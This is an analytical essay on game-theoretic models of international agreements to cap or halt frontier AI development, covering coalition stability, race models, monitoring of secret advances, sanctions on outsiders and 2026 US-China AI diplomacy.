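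Gan's model produces a similar shape without assuming a single prize. Better AI speeds up AI research, so a state that falls behind early also progresses more slowly later. He measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months at full speed. The illustration below uses his equations to calculate how far a state with less research compute would get in those 18 months if it learned nothing from others.

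| Research compute kept | Capability after 18 months | Capability lost with the latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | – |
| 75% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.26 |

A state loses the most by giving up the first quarter, even though Gan assumes diminishing returns to compute at each level of capability. If a state values capability in proportion to this scale, and the whole scale is worth v, a coalition's members make no cut until the coalition has about 0.95v members, when they cut research compute by more than 90 per cent in one step. With v = 4, for example, the stable coalition has four members.

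A compute limit can therefore support a coalition of two members or several, depending on whether the compute feeds back into research. The logarithmic curve may be reasonable for ordinary commercial uses of AI, where more compute serves more customers or gives slightly better answers. It is less plausible for a state that expects AI to automate AI research while the agreement is in force.

Agreement design can also change how much a state gains by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. Members risk less by staying in an agreement that gives a defector little advantage. All these examples treat a state's loss as fixed, although in a race that loss depends partly on whether the state's rivals stop too.

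### Cheap measures first, then a halt

MIRI does not expect states to accept a halt immediately. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. The two-technology model of coal, gas and solar can represent this plan, with the early measures replacing gas and the halt replacing solar.

Suppose the first measures achieve x = 0.3 of the restraint of a full halt and cost a = 0.35, while the halt costs c = 3.2 in total. Going from the first measures to the halt adds 0.7 units of restraint at an extra cost of 2.85, or about 4.07 per unit. Coalitions of two, three or four therefore adopt only the first measures, while larger ones halt. The table shows the choice each newcomer faces when there are six states.

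| Members n | What the members do | Newcomer's payoff if it joins | Payoff if it stays out | Joiner's gain g(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First measures | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | First measures | 0.55 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| 4 | First measures | 0.85 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
| 5 | Halt | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | Halt | 2.8 | 5 | −2.2 |

Coalitions of two and five are stable. Without the first measures, four states would halt. As with gas, the cheaper option can raise membership or lower it:

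| | Stable members | Share of the possible gains secured |
|---|---|---|
| Halt only | 4 | 67% |
| First measures available, small coalition | 2 | 17% |
| First measures available, large coalition | 5 | 83% |

A staged plan could stall at two members, because a third or fourth state each loses 0.05 by joining unless a fifth follows. Three more states would have to join together, but the loss is small enough that a small inducement could keep them joining one at a time.

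As with sufficiently cheap gas, the trap disappears if the first measures are worth their cost to a state acting alone. At a cost of 0.25, for example, five would be the only stable size. Evidence like the company pauses matters most here, because if states would take some precautions anyway, the agreement only needs to attract members for its second stage.

The coalition of five holds together because the other four would go back to the first measures if one member left. Finke's withdrawal clause is compatible with this threat, but MIRI's plan relies on a different one. MIRI's governance team explains that a state that leaves would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large chip clusters. If it then raced towards superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyber operations or the seizure of its hardware. They would keep their own halt in place, so the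 departing state would face coercion instead of the loss of their restraint. Such a treaty could hold more members than the model predicts, but only if its members were willing to use force against a major power.

The large coalition is as sensitive to small changes in cost as the one in the solar example. If a halt cost 3.12 instead of 3.2, only the coalition of two would remain stable. At 3.1 or slightly less, a coalition of four would be stable again.

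### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy in 2026 has dealt with measures even milder than the first stage in this example. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led American officials in May to explore an emergency channel with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

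At a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA expected a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive AI governance. One of them noted that before such a system can work, each government needs domestic rules that require companies to report incidents, and the two governments have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

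Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

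In early December, days before Trump and Xi's next meeting, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described growing contact between the US and Chinese militaries. No reported agreement between the two governments by then limits training, research or the number of chips a state may use. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described AI chips and export controls as unresolved disputes, and Trump has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence.

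In the model, an incident channel has a very low cost and supplies very little restraint. If x and a were both 0.02, four of the six states would still halt at c = 3.2, as in the earlier result. The channel's value probably lies in what governments learn from it. By exchanging incident reports and testing methods, they may learn how large the risks are and whether they can verify each other's claims, which would change their estimates of b and c.

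### How to tell which cost curve is right

Governments could ask their analysts what the state would lose by cutting frontier compute by 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the three curves imply different answers. If the loss from each further unit cut rises at an increasing rate, the compute-cap model fits. If most of the loss comes with the first deep cut, the choice is effectively between continuing and halting. A small loss up to some point, followed by a large jump, would support the staged model.

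The value of a lead also affects how a state's losses grow with delay. They grow gradually if a six-month delay means losing roughly six months of benefits, but not if the first country to reach a capability can stop others from catching up. In Gan's example, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a secret advance would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to be decisive. The present American lead is about that long, and China was still close enough in October 2026 to believe it could catch up, according to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA. This suggests that a lead of several months has not been decisive so far, though it might become so if AI begins to automate AI research.

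Negotiations would provide more direct evidence. States with the logarithmic cost curve would bargain over the level of a cap and accept a slightly tighter one as each new member joined. States that expected a decisive capability would reject every intermediate cap but accept a near-complete halt once they had enough partners. An early refusal to discuss moderate caps would therefore be weak evidence that a larger group could not agree to stop.

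## What AI restraint gains a state, and how rivalry changes the answer

The coalition sizes for compute caps and halts depend on the assumption that benefits are linear, so that every unit of restraint is worth the same to each state. That assumption may fail if any single programme could cause a catastrophe for everyone. If four of five dangerous programmes halt, all five states are still exposed to the last one, so the fifth halt may be worth far more than the first.

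### Five independent risks

In this illustration, five states each run a frontier AI programme, and each programme independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that ruins all five. Each state's payoff is 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if there is one. Halting its programme lowers its payoff by 0.25. If n programmes are running, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Programmes halted | Survival, p = 0.3 | Added by the latest halt | Survival, p = 0.1 | Added by the latest halt |
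|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | – | 0.59 | – |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 |

At p = 0.3, a coalition of all five is stable. A state that left would save 0.25 but lower everyone's chance of survival from 1 to 0.7, so it stays even if it expects the other four to keep halting. But no state would halt alone, because the first halt raises the chance of survival by only 0.07. As in the coordination games with thresholds, the states can settle on everybody halting or on nobody halting.

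Three states are enough to start an agreement, because if they halt together, each gets 0.24 instead of 0.17. If a fourth state expected the fifth to race regardless, it would get 0.45 by joining and 0.49 by staying out, so the agreement could stall at three. But once four have halted, the fifth gains by halting too. A fourth state that foresees this expects 0.75 from joining, so it joins.

At p = 0.1, four states join. The fifth stays out because joining would raise the chance of survival by only 0.1, less than the 0.25 it would lose by halting its programme. It gets 0.9, while each member gets 0.65. If one member left, the other three would no longer halt their programmes, because doing so would raise the chance of survival by only 0.22, and each would lose 0.25. The state that left would then get 0.59 instead of 0.65, so no member leaves.

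### When larger gains bring larger coalitions

The gains from cooperation are 0.80 at p = 0.1 and 2.91 at p = 0.3. Between these two cases, larger gains bring a larger coalition, the opposite of the inverse link. Other values of p show that this is only part of the pattern:

| Risk per programme p | Possible gain | Stable members | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.08 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4 | 69% |
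| 0.2 | 2.11 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 2.91 | 5 | 100% |

In the first three rows, membership falls as the possible gain rises, which is the inverse link again. A higher risk makes halting worthwhile for a smaller group, so fewer members are indispensable and the rest can free-ride. The link no longer holds once p passes 0.25, because the last state to halt then gains more from halting than it loses, so it no longer benefits from free-riding.

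A risk of 0.3 per programme is a very pessimistic assumption, since it gives five programmes a combined 83 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses an estimate of 15 per cent for the tail risk of a catastrophic outcome, but notes that the underlying studies face considerable model uncertainty. Three states would join if each of the five programmes carried a 15 per cent risk, but none would if 15 per cent were the combined risk from all five, because each state that halted would give up 0.25 to remove a risk of 0.15.

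### Risks with a common cause

The programmes use similar methods, so they may all be dangerous or all be safe, rather than failing independently. Suppose the shared methods are unsafe with probability p, and that if they are, any programme still running causes the catastrophe. If p = 0.3, the probability of survival stays at 0.7 until the last programme halts, then rises to 1.

The coalition of five is still stable, because each state gets 0.75 inside it. If one left, restraint by the other four would achieve nothing, so they would restart and everyone would get 0.7. But the possible gain from cooperation falls from 2.91 to 0.25. At p = 0.1, the states would be worse off if all five cooperated than if none did.

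*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a competitor waits or deploys, because the risk appears identically in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the comparison. In the illustration, it cancels out when the risks have a common cause and a state expects at least one other to race, since the state's own halt would leave the chance of survival at 0.7. It does not cancel out when the risks are independent, because every halt then improves the chance of survival.

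*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race under the opposite assumption, that a disaster harms only the competitor that took the risk. One competitor's caution then does not protect the others, and a treaty has no shared danger to remove.

A state's restraint can make other states less safe. Gan simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind, each with its own risk of causing a catastrophe. If both race at full speed, the combined risk is 80 per cent, and the follower's programme contributes 13 points of that. If only the leader caps its monthly risk, the combined risk rises to 97 per cent and the follower's contribution to 47 points. The cap slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that stage.

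In the same simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader does much better, cutting the combined risk to 29 per cent if safety research continues. But this estimate depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If both programmes run to completion, the leader's pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. So the value of one state's restraint depends heavily on what the remaining programmes can still do.

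### States that disagree about the danger

Governments also act on their own estimates of p. In the coalition of five, a state stays only if its estimate is at least 0.25. Suppose four states put the risk from each programme at 0.3 and the fifth puts it at 0.1. The fifth state leaves because it expects a payoff of 0.9 outside the coalition and 0.75 inside.

The sceptic's departure also gives another member a reason to leave. While the sceptic races, each of the four remaining members gets 0.45, but one of them could get 0.49 by leaving. The coalition therefore shrinks to three, with two programmes running, and the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.49 by the members' own estimate. Persuading the sceptic that the risk exceeds 0.25 would bring both states back.

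Disagreement this large is realistic. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing frontier AI. But President Trump has opposed controls that might stifle the technology.

### The prize for racing alone

So far, a state that left the agreement gained only the cost it saved, but it might also gain a lead over every rival. Suppose a state that races while all the others have halted expects an extra 0.1 from its lead. By halting, it would give up 0.35 in total, more than the 0.3 that the last halt is worth. At p = 0.3, it would get 0.8 by leaving the coalition of five and 0.75 by staying, so the coalition fails. The same would happen if the lead were worth anything above 0.05.

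After the sceptic leaves, one of the other four states leaves too, because it prefers 0.49 outside to 0.45 inside. It gets no prize, since it would not be racing alone. The remaining three members secure 30 per cent of the possible gain.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states considering a moratorium and describes a similar situation, which it calls the preemption world. Both states race in this world, even if they accept that a race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. In another of the model's worlds, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each worries that the other will exploit its restraint. The illustration moves from this world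 towards the preemption world as the prize grows.

Fear of a rival's lead can also help keep states in an agreement. Suppose a sole racer's lead would lower the payoff of each of the other four states by 0.2. If one state left and the other four kept their programmes halted, their payoffs would total 1.0. If they restarted one programme to deny the rival its lead, the total would be 1.21, so they would restart it. The state that left would then get 0.49 instead of 0.8, and it would do better to stay. This works only if the others notice the departure and can catch up before the lead becomes decisive.

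### More teams, more danger

The best-known model of an AI race has many competitors but no treaty. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) consider n teams that can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

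A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's capability, all teams choose the same safety level. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

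s = µ/(en),

as long as this is below 1. The table applies the formula to µ = 1.

| Teams racing | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

When e = 1, each team that drops out reduces the risk by more than the last, as with independent risks. Here, though, this happens because the remaining teams take more care when they have fewer rivals.

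The payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to check whether a team would drop out, a question they do not ask. At e = 1, a team in a five-way race expects a payoff of 0.04 and would get nothing by leaving, so it races. At e = 0.5, it expects 0.24 if it races and 0.25 if it leaves, provided it loses nothing else by leaving. Two more teams would leave for the same reason, and the remaining two would take full precautions. Moderate rivalry can therefore produce restraint without a treaty, but under intense rivalry no team leaves, even though four out of five races end in disaster.

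They also find that information can increase the danger. With two teams and e = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent when the teams know their own capabilities, and stays at 67 per cent when they also know each other's. This may be a drawback of agreements that begin with transparency, if states disclose how advanced their programmes are as well as how dangerous they are.

### Two states and a risky technology

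The later paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) replaces teams with two states whose knowledge grows over time. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait until the technology is safer. A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, −1 if either side causes a disaster, and −q if the contest never ends. The paper assumes q < e < 1, so both states prefer losing to a disaster.

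The outcome depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state deploys it. In their example with e = 0.3, where one state begins ahead:

- Below about 17 per cent, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back.
- Above about 20 per cent, the leader can hold back as well, and the two deploy a weaker version once they are level.

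More danger can therefore produce more restraint, as it does in the illustration when p passes 0.25. This also means a safety improvement can do harm. If research lowered the risk from 18 to 16 per cent, the state that was behind would start deploying, and the overall chance of a disaster would rise.

Stafford and colleagues also find that higher enmity never makes the race safer. When enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners to catch up, and the danger can fall once it has caught up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. The prize in the five-state example has the same effect on membership.

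*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion for two companies advancing towards a safety limit that rises over time. Higher risk, faster safety progress and more patient companies all favour slowing down. But racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can develop AI.

Unlike these models, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, includes an agreement between a leader and a laggard. The laggard gives up the dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries, much as nuclear powers offered civilian technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cash payments would not work, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement.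 When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### Would the leader sign?

Two papers calculate directly whether rivals would keep an AI agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, study processors attached to AI chips that would prove how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. Their appendix models two powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning a race is worth U, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If the agreement collapses into a race, the probability of a catastrophe is D. The first state to defect wins the race with probability W, if there is no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

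U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

In their example, where U = 1.5 and D = 0.1, the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 per cent. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 50 per cent, because the other side can start racing almost at once.

For the catastrophe risk, they draw on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume a higher risk for a race without coordination.

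Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable regardless of W if D exceeds 1/U, which is 67 per cent in the example. But their own inequality gives a lower threshold of 1 − 1/U, or 33 per cent, so they understate how often cooperation is safe from defection.

They treat joining as the same decision, except that one state may begin well ahead. They suggest that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might join. With their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for cooperation. It would join if the catastrophe risk were above 17 per cent instead of 10, or if the laggard's concessions made the agreement worth 8 per cent more to the leader.

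### Catching a secret advance

Gan's agreement is also between two countries. Each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, which they would split equally under an agreement or in an open race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, while pausing costs 0.2. Gan chose these values for illustration, and they give the following payoffs before the cost of monitoring:

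| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Advancing secretly while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| Pausing while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country gains by advancing its AI, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country caught cheating in time faces an open race and gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. A 32 per cent chance of being caught reduces the expected payoff of cheating to 2.5, the same as the payoff from a joint pause. Since a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, each is willing to spend up to 1.5 on monitoring, and the agreement works as long as adequate monitoring costs no more than that.

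With these payoffs, the first country's pause raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points and the second's by 10. If the risks were independent, the second pause would add more than the first. A country that expects the other to pause therefore has less reason to pause too than in the five-state illustration.

The 18.9-month pause found earlier depends on one country being clearly ahead. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would accept, so the agreement could not start. If both countries also had to match each other's safety research, the pause in the original case could last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and cheating less tempting.

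Extreme danger can undermine the agreement. Gan repeats the calculation with the simulation's own figures, an 80 per cent risk from racing and a 2.3 per cent risk from a 36-month joint pause. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart is not credible, so at first no amount of monitoring deters the rival. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can operate until month 10.4. In the illustration with five independent risks, greater danger secured full membership because no state wanted to be the last one racing. Here each country is willing to race alone, so the agreement depends on punishment, which greater danger makes harder to carry out.

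### No estimated coalition model for AI

No published paper appears to have estimated a coalition model for AI in which several states decide whether to join and the evidence determines the shape of their payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues model many teams, but the teams don't decide whether to join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie, Gan, and Stafford and Trager model agreements between only two parties. The models in which many states decide whether to join concern environmental treaties.

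Two-state models cannot test the small-coalition result, because a coalition of two already includes everyone. They show when a pair would keep a bargain, but not whether a third state would join the pair or free-ride on it. Their numbers are also mostly assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their result is sensitive to how much a state values winning.

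### Penalties for staying out

Under one proposal, middle powers, which are too weak to compete in the AI race themselves, would start an agreement without the superpowers. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider kept working towards superintelligence, members would escalate through sanctions and embargoes to its full economic isolation.

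Such penalties make staying outside less attractive without changing the survival figures or what a state loses by halting its programme. In the five-state example with p = 0.3 and a prize of 0.1, a penalty of 0.04 on each outsider brings in the fourth state, and 0.05 brings in the fifth, restoring the agreement that the prize had destroyed.

The penalty may depend on how many states impose it. If each member's sanctions lower an outsider's payoff by 0.013, four members could attract a fifth, but three could not attract a fourth. A coalition that starts small might then stay small even though a larger one would hold together.

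Members must also be willing to bear their own losses from reduced trade. The four have good reason to accept those losses while sanctions might persuade the fifth state to join, because each would gain 0.3 if it did. If the fifth made clear that it would never join, sanctions would only cost the members money, so the threat to impose them would be less credible.

A middle power without a frontier programme has nothing dangerous to halt, so its membership adds pressure on a superpower but no direct safety. That pressure has to match what the superpower expects to win. If the prize for racing alone were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the penalty would have to be at least 0.45, almost half of what the superpower has at stake.
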